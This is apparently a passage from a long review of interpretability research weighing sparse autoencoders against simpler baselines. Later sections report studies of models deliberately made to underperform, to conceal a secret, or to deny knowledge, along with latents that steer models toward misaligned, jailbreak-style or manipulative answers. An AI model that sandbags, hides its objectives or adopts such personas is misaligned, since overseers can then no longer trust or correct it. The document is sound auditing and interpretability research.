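In the next case, the misleading cue was known from the start and the task was to remove it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues tested a method called SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They trained a classifier to distinguish nurses from professors on a set where all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. Such a classifier can succeed by learning gender instead of profession, and it then fails on a balanced test set.

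SHIFT has three main steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person read the texts on which each latent is active and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero. The classifier can then be retrained.

Some latents in the test were active on medical or academic terms, which are relevant. Others detected the word "he" or women's names.

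A blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this makes the task too easy. If the gender latents mainly detect particular words, deleting those words should work just as well. The post tests this with a probe on the embedding layer, where each word still has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on its neighbours. The probe averages these vectors over the biography, so its score is

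w·x + b = (1/n) [w·e(t₁) + … + w·e(tₙ)] + b

Each word adds a fixed amount, regardless of word order. Removing "she" subtracts exactly that word's amount and slightly increases the weight of every remaining word.

When trained on the biased set with the gendered words deleted, the probe classified 92.7% of the balanced set correctly. A probe trained on unbiased data, which ought to be the upper limit, reached 89%. The result comes from a single random seed, so the gap between the two probably means little. The model was also different from the one Marks and colleagues used, and the same approach worked less well on embeddings from Pythia, the model family in their original test. The figures therefore show that a very simple classifier can tell nurses from professors without the gendered words, but not that deletion beats SHIFT.

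Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had expected, and says he is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. But he says the point was to remove a known gender cue without any data labelled by gender. As far as he knows, the only other technique that can do this is the concept bottleneck network, which predicts from a list of named concepts. He says discovering the cue was never the impressive part, and he isn't sure interpretability helps with that.

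Deleting gendered words doesn't require gender labels either. It requires a list of those words, which someone can write from general knowledge, and SHIFT relies on similar knowledge when a person decides which latents are about gender. Word deletion therefore meets Marks's condition on Bias in Bios. It would fail for a concept that a list of words can't capture, such as Marks's example of the difference between a model giving the answer it believes and giving the answer it thinks the user believes.

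SHIFT might also reveal a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion starts with a known one. But token statistics could find the cue here. Comparing word counts for the two professions would almost certainly rank "she" and "he" among the words that differ most, alongside words such as "patients" and "research". A person would then have to decide which words are irrelevant, much as they do with latents in SHIFT.

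Later studies have often dropped the condition that Marks considers essential. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a probe trained to predict gender to choose which latents to remove, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chooses them by their effect on the balanced set. With that much information about gender, a researcher could train the classifier on balanced data instead. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the manual step and compares its method with six alternatives, which include SHIFT and a concept bottleneck but not deleting gendered words.

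An experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues shows that choosing latents by their labels is also risky. They trained a probe on eight latents to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested it on sentences in another language. A language model ranked the latents by the relevance of their labels, and dropping the low-ranked ones raised the probe's AUROC by 0.024. But the top-ranked latent, labelled as representing living rooms and parlours, fell from a nearly perfect AUROC in English to 0.64 in the other language. The lowest-ranked latent, labelled as representing laboratory equipment, scored 0.65 in that language, the highest of the eight. The researchers suggest that either the labels need improvement or the test set is unusual in some way.

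### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

The strongest evidence in favour of the dictionary comes from a different kind of problem, where the researcher has many texts, a number attached to each, and no idea what connects them. The texts might be news headlines, and the numbers might show how much engagement each one received. Peng and colleagues describe a method for this by Movva and colleagues (2025):

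1. Convert each text to an embedding and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number.
3. Have a language model label those latents. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protest get more engagement".

Researchers can then test the hypotheses without the SAE. A person or a language model marks which texts contain the concept, and the researchers compare average engagement for texts with and without it. This test can expose a latent that misses some relevant texts or has a misleading label. In classification or steering, the same fault would directly make the results worse.

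Movva and colleagues compared the method with four alternatives:

- n-grams, which are counts of single words and short phrases
- topic models, which group words that tend to occur together
- prompting a language model to propose hypotheses
- the same method without the SAE, selecting single dimensions of the embedding instead

Peng and colleagues report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives and that human raters found them more helpful, but they don't say how large the advantage was. Movva is also a lead author of their paper, so this is partly his account of his own method.

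Word counts can miss a concept that texts express in different words. Peng and colleagues list seven headlines that activate a latent for protest and dissent. A search for "protest" would find four of them but miss "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?" and two others. In speeches from the US Congress, one latent activates on complaints about inaction, such as "There is no action whatsoever in this bill" and a remark about kicking the can. Each complaint uses different words, so no single phrase is likely to be common enough to stand out. A few other latents are no better than a keyword, such as one that activates on people named Katie or Kathryn.

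The fourth alternative is the most direct test of the SAE, because it leaves the other steps unchanged. But it is a weak baseline, because a single dimension of an embedding usually mixes several concepts, as a single neuron does, so a language model will have trouble labelling it. A better test would be to fit one regression to the whole embedding and read the texts that score highest, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe. That method would probably find the strongest predictor and miss the weaker ones.

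Prompting may also be able to do better than it did in this comparison. In model diffing, a better-designed language-model pipeline nearly closed the gap left by an earlier one. Something similar could happen here, although the task is harder because the model has to relate thousands of texts to a number instead of comparing two answers to the same prompt. For now, the grade for these hypotheses is "not matched".

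Developers train chatbots on preference data, which record people's choices between two responses. In a related study, Movva and colleagues applied SAEs to such data and looked for latents that predicted the choice. They found that people chose toxic responses unusually often and responses emphasising environmental sustainability unusually rarely. A model trained on these data may learn to be toxic or to avoid the subject of sustainability.

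Peng and colleagues mention no simpler baseline for this result, so it gets no grade. The first finding would be easier to reach by other means than the second, because many developers already have a toxicity classifier they could run on the winning and losing responses. A keyword search for terms such as "sustainable" would reveal the second, but someone would have to think of the topic first. Token statistics might help with that, since the winning and losing responses already form two groups to compare.

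Spelling is an even less obvious example. Peng and colleagues report that Tjuatja and Neubig used SAEs to compare two sizes of the OLMo2 model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Few people would think to search for the keyword "wood", and the search would mostly return texts about timber.

### Tracing persona latents to web pages

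After finding latents that can make a model misaligned, Vetter and colleagues worked backward to learn what kind of text such latents come from. The training data of their four models is not public, so they instead used one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, from the data collection behind the open Olmo 3 models.

They ran every page through a model and its SAE and scored page y for latent i by the latent's average activity:

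Zᵢ(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ aᵢ(yₜ)

where |y| is the number of tokens and aᵢ(yₜ) is the latent's activity on token t. They used the average because the maximum would favour pages with a single striking word. They did this for 23 latents and read the 1,000 highest-scoring pages for each. The scan took several days per model, and about eight for the largest, Gemma 3 27B.

Three themes recurred. One was villains, often from fan sites about fictional characters. Another was domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The third was a tone, such as sarcasm or mockery, on almost any subject. For some latents, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top pages.

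These pages activate a latent, but they don't show where the model learned it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't have the computing budget to add or remove such pages during pre-training. When they fine-tuned the models on each latent's top 1,000 pages, the latent's activity rose in 21 of 23 cases.

The pages did not make the models coherently misaligned, even when lightly edited to read like a chatbot's answers. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model used the same pages only as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate rose to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, and the answers stayed mostly coherent. With random pages as inspiration, the rate was 4.0% under the same settings. Across four such comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times higher with the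 selected pages.

It isn't clear how much of this difference is due to the latent. Before generating the questions and answers, Vetter and colleagues took the top 50,000 pages for a latent and had a language model score them for quality and for whether they normalised manipulation, coercive control or similar behaviour. They eventually kept 1,000. The random pages came from a sample of only 1,100, which left almost no room for such filtering. The selected pages may therefore have had more effect because a language model had picked out the harmful ones.

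The scoring prompt could have been used to search all million pages without an SAE. It names the concept in plain words, and the concept is fairly obvious to anyone studying misalignment. The search would have taken 20 times as many queries, but the pages it found would be a better baseline than random ones.

### Which query would have found the pages?

Vetter and colleagues didn't compare their ranking with a text search. Whether a search would have found the same pages depends on the query, and the obvious first queries are the latents' labels. The table lists five of the latents and, for each, the highest rate of misaligned answers that steering produced while the model stayed coherent.

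| Latent | Misaligned answers when steered | A text query that might find similar pages | Would someone have thought of it without the latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona (Gemma 3 27B) | 62% | Villains who enjoy cruelty and power | Probably, since earlier work had mentioned a malicious persona |
| Moralising about gender roles (Gemma 2 9B) | 35% | Opinion pieces on how men and women should behave | Unlikely |
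| Propagandistic praise (Llama 3.1 8B) | 25% | Extravagant praise of leaders | Unlikely |
| Gaslighting and abuse in relationships (Llama 3.1 8B) | 21% | Accounts of controlling partners | Possibly |
| Sarcastic asides (Gemma 3 27B) | 11% | Sarcastic writing on any subject | Only after OpenAI had reported sarcasm latents |

Copying a latent's label into a search box may not work. The label in the first row describes attempts to talk an assistant into an uncensored or evil mode. A semantic search for that would probably return articles about jailbreaking chatbots, but the latent's top pages were mainly about villains. Reading those pages would suggest a better query, but the researcher would not have them yet.

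The words that the latent makes the model more likely to write are a more useful clue. For this latent, they include "sinister", "sadistic", "nefarious" and "murderous", and a keyword search for those would probably find many passages about villains. But this doesn't work for every latent. The list for a Gemma 2 latent about rousing people to collective action consists of fragments such as "zewski" and "irvana".

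Sarcasm is also difficult to search for, because an embedding of a web page is likely to reflect its subject more than its tone. A search for "sarcastic writing" may return articles about sarcasm. The latent responds to sarcastic passages whatever their subject. A difference-of-means vector built from sarcastic and sincere versions of the same texts could rank the pages similarly, but someone would have to suspect sarcasm already to build it.

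Checking this would take fairly little compute, because the pages need to be embedded only once and can then be searched with any number of queries. For each latent, a researcher could compare the top 1,000 pages from a semantic search with the top 1,000 from the SAE. Two random selections of that size from a million pages would share one page on average, so even an overlap of 50 would be far more than chance. A low overlap would not show that the semantic search had failed, since two searches can find different pages about the same kind of villain. The researcher would also need to generate questions and answers from both sets of pages, with the same filtering, and see which makes a model more misaligned.

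## Replacing the dictionary with neurons or other unlabelled methods

When a latent leads researchers to a theme that nobody had thought to search for, the finding may have depended on searching without labels, which other tools can also do, rather than on the sparse dictionary. A comparison with probes can't settle this, because it tests only whether labels would have been enough. If a probe fails, or works only because someone already knew the answer, the finding may have needed an unlabelled search, but not necessarily a trained dictionary. For differences between models, researchers can already search with neither labels nor a dictionary by having a language model compare the models' answers.

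To test whether the dictionary matters, researchers have to replace it with another source of unlabelled units. The candidates are principal components, clusters, the model's own neurons, and dictionaries with random directions.

### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) adds further directions to the first principal component, each at right angles to the earlier ones and covering as much of the remaining variation as possible. It takes little compute and needs no labels, but it returns at most one direction per dimension, which is too few if the model uses superposition.

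The toy model from the first section has three neurons and four concepts, so PCA can't give each concept its own component. The variance of the model's six activations is 3/4 along the French direction, (1, 1, 1), and 4/3 along every perpendicular direction, so PCA finds French exactly but ranks it last. The other two components have to cover cooking, law and sport. One possible component, (1, −1, 0), is positive for cooking, negative for law and zero for sport. A person could make sense of it, but it doesn't represent a single topic.

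Clustering sorts activations into groups of near neighbours. With three clusters, each contains the French and English sentences on one topic, so the clusters recover the topics but not the language. Two clusters don't separate the languages either, because the tightest split divides one topic from the other two. Clustering is limited because each sentence can belong to only one cluster, whereas a dictionary can describe a sentence with one latent for French and another for cooking.

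The studies of sentiment and honesty described earlier also used principal components, but in a targeted way, on prompts that the researchers had built around a chosen concept. For an unlabelled comparison, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scored automatic descriptions of directions in the small model Pythia-70M. Descriptions of their dictionary directions scored higher than those of the baseline directions. A latent can respond to only one end of a direction, which might give dictionaries an unfair advantage, but they found that this didn't explain the gap.

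### The model's own neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training. Most researchers who trace circuits stopped using them because so many are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs used the wrong set of values.

An MLP in Llama 3.1 8B computes

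h = SiLU(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)

m = Wh

where G, U and W are matrices, SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of h are the neuron activations, and m is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the entries of m. But the nonlinear step acts on each entry of h separately, which encourages the model to line up its features with those entries, and multiplying by W then mixes them together. When Arora and colleagues used h instead of m, their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

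Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. To test a set of neurons, they replaced every other neuron's activation with its average and calculated

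faithfulness = (D with only the circuit intact − D with nothing intact) / (D of the full model − D with nothing intact)

where D is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the same fraction should then fall to 0.

They chose the neurons by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one contributes to D:

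score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] · ∂D/∂v

v(x) is the neuron's activation on a sentence, and v(x′) is its activation on the other sentence in the pair. If the activations are 3 and 1, and each extra unit of activation adds 0.4 to D, the score is 0.8.

Because the slope ∂D/∂v can change between the two activations, the usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages it over several points, ten in this case. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which needs only one calculation. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of SiLU as constants. The MLP then becomes a product of two terms that both grow with x, so a 1% increase in x raises the product by about 2%. RelP halves the product's slope to avoid counting the contribution twice.

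With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. That matched circuits made from SAE latents of the same MLPs, even though the SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. Neuron circuits also came close to SAE circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The method still worked when the researchers scored neurons on single sentences instead of pairs. This helps in an open-ended search, where there may be no obvious sentence to compare with.

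Subject-verb agreement is a simple task because the answer depends on one property of one noun. A small circuit also shows only that few neurons matter for the task, not that a person can understand them.

Arora and colleagues also note that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their tracing method with neurons in place of CLT latents. The only neuron baseline in that work selected neurons by how active they were, so it is unknown how much the CLT improved on neurons.

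### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues used CLT latents to show these two steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for them among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

The researchers added up the model's scores for its five most likely next tokens and traced the total back to individual neurons, keeping those that contributed at least 0.5%. They excluded 12 neurons that are active on almost any input. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. After reading automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, they picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: two neurons for Dallas, two for Texas, six for states, six for capitals, four that lead the model to name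 a capital, and three that lead it to say "Austin".

The groups match the categories in the CLT study, although some neurons fit their group only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group to words ending in "un".

Next, they chose a factor between −4 and 4 for each group and multiplied the group's activations by it. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except the one for states, or five of the six. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single neuron from the "name a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state.

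On the scale used for earlier findings, the concepts and their causal role are "matched with the answer in hand". The tracing needed neither labels nor a dictionary, but the question and the six categories came from the CLT study. The researchers kept 23 of the neurons they had traced, fewer than a tenth, and someone who had never seen the CLT result might have picked different ones. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the two steps can be shown without a trained dictionary, at least in Llama.

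Arora and colleagues repeated two more of the CLT case studies, on addition and on antonyms in several languages. They also used the method to study how a model represents its user, which earlier circuit tracing work had not covered.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Another approach keeps the SAE but stops part of it from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

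- Fixed directions: each latent's direction is random and never changes, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
- Nearly fixed directions: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- Fixed encoder: a random projection determines what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

The table gives the results for one SAE design. The probing test measures how accurately the single best latent detects a labelled concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

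| Measure | Fully trained | Fixed directions | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the latents were also about as accurate for the SAE with nearly fixed directions (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

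Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but the trained SAEs did better in many of their own significance tests. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version, the tests could easily have missed small differences in the remaining comparisons. The headline figures also use the best baseline for each measure. Fixed directions come closest on probing and nearly fixed directions on editing, but no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every measure.

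The nearly fixed directions are also less random than they sound. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

where f is any unit vector at right angles to r. So training can give a latent a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it needs, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. Part of the explanation may be that the encoder was free to learn throughout.

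The fixed encoder gives the clearest reason to be cautious about probing scores. Among tens of thousands of random projections, some will correlate with almost any concept, and probing uses the labels to select the best one. A high score for the best latent is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary isolated the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. This adds to the earlier doubt that success on common concepts carries over to rare ones.

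### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model rather than the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of its usual vector for each token.

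Automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE often scored similarly for trained and random models, especially the larger models, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures also often failed to separate trained models from random ones.

An SAE trained on a random network's activations can still learn latents that are very easy to describe. The network receives the same vector each time a given word occurs, so its activations carry information about which word is in the input, and the SAE can learn a latent for that word.

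A different measure did separate the models. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t. The entropy is then

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as latents became less tied to particular words. In random models, it stayed lower and didn't show the same rise. The noise control also had high entropy, because its tokens have no consistent vectors. A latent therefore needs both high entropy and an accurate description to count as an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

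They also cite two cases in which trained and random models did differ. In chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. The other case used description scores on one-layer language models, which fits their own finding that the gap is larger in small models.

These checks cast more doubt on the general scores used to judge dictionaries than on particular findings. Neither group tried to rediscover a published result using its random version. A latent that is active on a single name may need no learned computation. But showing that a latent turns a well-behaved model malicious requires a model that can write coherent answers, which an untrained model can't do.

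### Readable units and researcher time

Even if neurons hold the same information as a dictionary's latents, the dictionary could be worth training because latents are easier to interpret. One clearly labelled latent may save a researcher from working out what dozens of neurons have in common.

In their addition experiment, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 10,000 sums and used the answers as labels to find neurons that matter for particular last digits. One neuron's attribution score picked out sums ending in 1 with an AUROC of 0.999, yet its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentioned the format of years. Someone reading the descriptions would probably have passed over both neurons. This part of the work is targeted because it used labels to find them.

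Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced the connections between neurons for subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. But SAE circuits for that task needed about as many units as neuron circuits, so they would be easier to interpret only if their individual units were clearer, and SAE latents can also have misleading labels.

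Automated scores suggest that transcoder latents are only slightly clearer than ordinary neurons. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the changes that reasoning training makes to a model's MLPs. Descriptions of the latents scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the texts that activated them most, compared with 0.80 for ordinary neurons. Random models can also do well on this kind of test, so a gap of a few hundredths is weak evidence of how long a person would need to understand either.

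Software may reduce the work of interpreting neurons. *ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers as the neuron paper, groups the neurons in a circuit and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise what activates each group and what the group contributes to the output. It applies this method to the capital-city questions, among other tasks. The method could also make latents easier to interpret, so a fair comparison would have to use it for both neurons and latents.

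A direct test would measure researchers' time. Several people would each study a few unexplained behaviours in the same model, using a different kind of unit for each: single neurons, groups of neurons, latents from a trained dictionary, or latents with random directions. The order would vary from person to person so that differences in skill cancel out. Everyone would get the same attribution method, the same number of example texts, and descriptions from the same language model. The organisers would record how long each person took to propose a mechanism that passed a causal test fixed in advance, how many wrong proposals came first, and how often the person gave up.

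The result would show when a dictionary pays for itself:

number of findings needed = cost of training the dictionary / (cost of labour per finding with neurons − cost of labour per finding with latents)

Suppose training a dictionary costs $12,000 and using its latents saves six hours per finding, at $100 an hour. The dictionary then pays for itself after 20 findings. If the latents save no time, time savings can't justify the cost of training, however many findings there are.

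## Allowing for hindsight

The payback formula assumes that somebody has already chosen a behaviour to explain. In most re-derivations, the researchers also know the concept, so they can write the contrasting prompts. They usually know which token to examine, and occasionally which layer. If they succeed, they have shown that a simple method can test the finding with few resources, but they did not have to search for the concept.

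Knowing the right concept in advance is more useful than knowing the right token, because nobody can try every concept. A computer can try every token in a prompt, so knowing the right one saves only computing time.

### What the rhyme replications started with

The four follow-up studies of rhyme planning borrowed different amounts from the original work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Study | Taken from earlier work | Worked out in the study |
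|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | The couplet task, the distinction between forward and backward planning, and the newline as a place to steer | The last word as a second place to steer, the best layer for each model, the regeneration test and two attention heads |
| Ma and Rui | The couplet task and its opening words, the newline, and the last word (from Maar and colleagues) | The layer where control passes to the newline, and five attention heads |
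| Hanna and Ameisen | The couplet task | A circuit in Qwen3, traced back from the rhyme word in up to 100 couplets per model |
| Jacopin | The procedure of suppressing one rhyme and injecting another at each position, and the newline as the expected site | The latents and the steering strength |

Even with the answer, Jacopin had a good deal of searching to do. He had no published steering strength to copy, so he had to find his own, and the best value ranged from 1 to 25 across his seven combinations of model and CLT. In one combination, swapping a single injected latent for another raised the target word's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold. He also had no software for tracing a finished line back through his CLTs, as Lindsey and colleagues had done, so he chose latents by the words they promote. This method favours latents that write a rhyme word over latents that plan one.

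The newline was probably the least valuable thing the replicators borrowed. Suppose a couplet prompt has 15 tokens and the model has 60 layers, which makes 900 places to patch. Ma and Rui sampled 100 lines for each place they tested, so a sweep of the whole prompt would require sampling 90,000 short lines. In Gemma-3-27B, that sweep would have found the newline even if no one had suspected it beforehand.

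By contrast, a researcher would write a pair of first lines, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", only after wondering when a model chooses its rhyme. But that question didn't come from the CLT either. Lindsey and colleagues chose the couplet themselves, and the CLT results contradicted their guess that the model would improvise.

### What a search would cost

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on having the right concept in mind. Suppose researchers without a dictionary list N candidate concepts and test them in random order, at a cost of c each, until they find the right one. Let p be the probability that the right concept is on the list at all. If it is, they need (N + 1)/2 tests on average. If it isn't, they run all N tests and find nothing. Dividing the expected cost of a search by its chance of success gives the average cost of a finding over many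 such searches:

cost per finding with a list = c × [(N + 1)/2 + N(1 − p)/p]

For a dictionary, let F be the cost of training it, I the cost of inspecting its latents, and q the probability that the person inspecting them recognises the right one. If each search needs a new dictionary, then

cost per finding with a dictionary = (F + I)/q

In a hypothetical example, a list has 200 concepts and each test costs $50. The dictionary costs $12,000 to train and $3,000 to inspect, and q = 0.5. A finding then costs $30,000 with a new dictionary, or $6,000 with one that somebody else has already trained and published.

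| p | Cost per finding with a list | Cheaper than a new dictionary? | Cheaper than a public dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,025 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | $6,136 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | $15,025 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | $95,025 | No | No |
| 0.01 | $995,025 | No | No |

The list is cheaper than a new dictionary if p is above about 0.29, and cheaper than a public one if p is above about 0.91. A re-derivation corresponds to N = 1 and p = 1, since the researchers test one concept and know it is the right one. Its cost of $50 is a correct measurement of c but does not measure p, and the verdict in the table depends on p.

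A longer list may save little money, and it produces more false alarms. If doubling the list to 400 concepts also doubles p from 0.1 to 0.2, the cost per finding falls only from $95,025 to $90,025. If each wrong concept has a 5% chance of passing the test, 200 tests yield about ten spurious results that somebody has to rule out. Testing the most plausible concepts first would help, as long as the right one is plausible.

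The dictionary figures are just as sensitive to q. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Using q = 0.25 instead of 0.5 doubles both dictionary figures, to $60,000 and $12,000.

### Judging p after the fact

Once a finding is public, people tend to overestimate how likely they were to think of it. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the general effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas and judged the probability of four possible outcomes. Those told that one of them had occurred gave it a higher probability than those who weren't told an outcome. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

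In the post that Marks was discussing, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe training probes to detect harmful requests. Using probes built on SAE latents, they noticed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as endings in brackets. They write that they "plausibly could have found the spurious correlations without SAEs given more time". They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who had found a similar cue with an ordinary probe, so the claim has some support. But they didn't test it, and they already knew about the brackets when they made it, so hindsight may have affected their estimate.

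They also removed these differences, found using the SAE, before comparing the SAE probes with ordinary ones. They acknowledge that this slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the misleading cues.

Fischhoff's result is a reason to discount the claim "we would have thought of it", but not to conclude that we wouldn't have. An estimate of p can be too high even if the true value is well above 0.29.

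In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, the grounds for accepting it. This distinction helps to separate the two claims. A probe that reproduces a finding belongs to the context of justification. It can justify the finding however anyone first came across it, and a dictionary-based claim is no more credible for its unusual origin. A finding's history still matters, though, because a high score on the data used to pick a latent is weak evidence, as with OpenAI's toxic persona latent.

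The sociologist Robert Merton's work on simultaneous discovery bears on p more directly. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that it is normal in science for several people to find the same thing independently. He thought many apparently lone discoverers had rivals who gave up when they heard they had been beaten. If this is right, most findings don't depend on any one team.

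Independent discoveries don't always show whether a finding depends on a particular tool. Soligo and colleagues found a misalignment direction without an SAE, and OpenAI found one with an SAE. Because the methods differed, these discoveries support the claim that researchers would have found such a direction even without SAEs. Arditi and Chen, who stopped their search when they learned of OpenAI's, fit Merton's description of the forestalled rival almost exactly. But they were also using SAEs, so their case shows only that a second team with dictionaries was close behind.

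Merton's argument also includes no estimate of the delay, which could be a month or ten years. It is hard to refute, too, because when a discovery has no known rivals, one can always say that its rivals gave up early.

### Hindsight on the dictionary's side

Defenders of simple methods can reply that the original findings also relied on hindsight. Researchers picked the rhyme prompt. OpenAI's team picked its ten latents by how well they produced misbehaviour the team already knew about, and named the latents afterwards.

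Lindsey and colleagues openly describe the success cases they report as "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They also grouped related latents by hand into the units that appear in their diagrams, and describe the results as subjective simplifications. They fixed the labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't rename a group to suit its effect. This protects the causal test from hindsight, but it doesn't remove the bias in which case studies they chose.

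The choice of layer can also depend on knowing the answer. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. In the model whose word was "smile", an SAE latent for smiling was strongly active at layer 32 while the model gave its hints. The researchers used that layer because they had often seen the secret word appear there. The same choice helped their other method, the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into next-word predictions without a dictionary.

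This reply weakens the case for dictionaries, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry, because choosing a promising prompt is different from knowing the result. Prompt selection matters mainly for estimating how much time inspection takes. If three prompts in four led to nothing worth reporting, the estimate should include the hours spent on those prompts as well as the hours spent on the rabbit.

A fair comparison therefore has to withhold the answer from both sides. Researchers have tried some ways of doing this.

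### Hiding a behaviour from the investigator

One design is to train a hidden behaviour into a model and then ask people who haven't been told what the behaviour is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier exercises of this kind with human teams. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Success rates for whole teams don't show how much any one tool contributed, and nobody can repeat the exercise with the same people once they know the answer.

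Researchers can use a language model as the investigator and repeat the investigation as often as they like. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One kind hints at a secret word. Another obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third answers as if the user has a particular gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret from the output of a single technique.

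For the SAE, the researchers gave the auditor the latents with the highest scores on

score = (average activity on selected tokens) × log(1/d)

where d measures how often the latent is active in general. A latent with an average activity of 2 that is active on 0.1% of tokens scores about 13.8. One with an average activity of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only about 3.5. This pushes aside latents that respond to almost everything.

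The SAE and the logit lens both consistently helped the auditor. But the most effective technique in every setting was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence, which needed no access to activations.

But the auditor was only partly blind, because Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for. In the third case, they told it that the model had learned the user's gender, and it only had to say which, so a random guess would have been right half the time. When the model-diffing pipelines examined a similar Gemma model without this kind of hint, they completely missed the model's assumption about gender. Finding the concept was most of the problem, and the researchers deliberately supplied it to make a single guess feasible for a small auditor.

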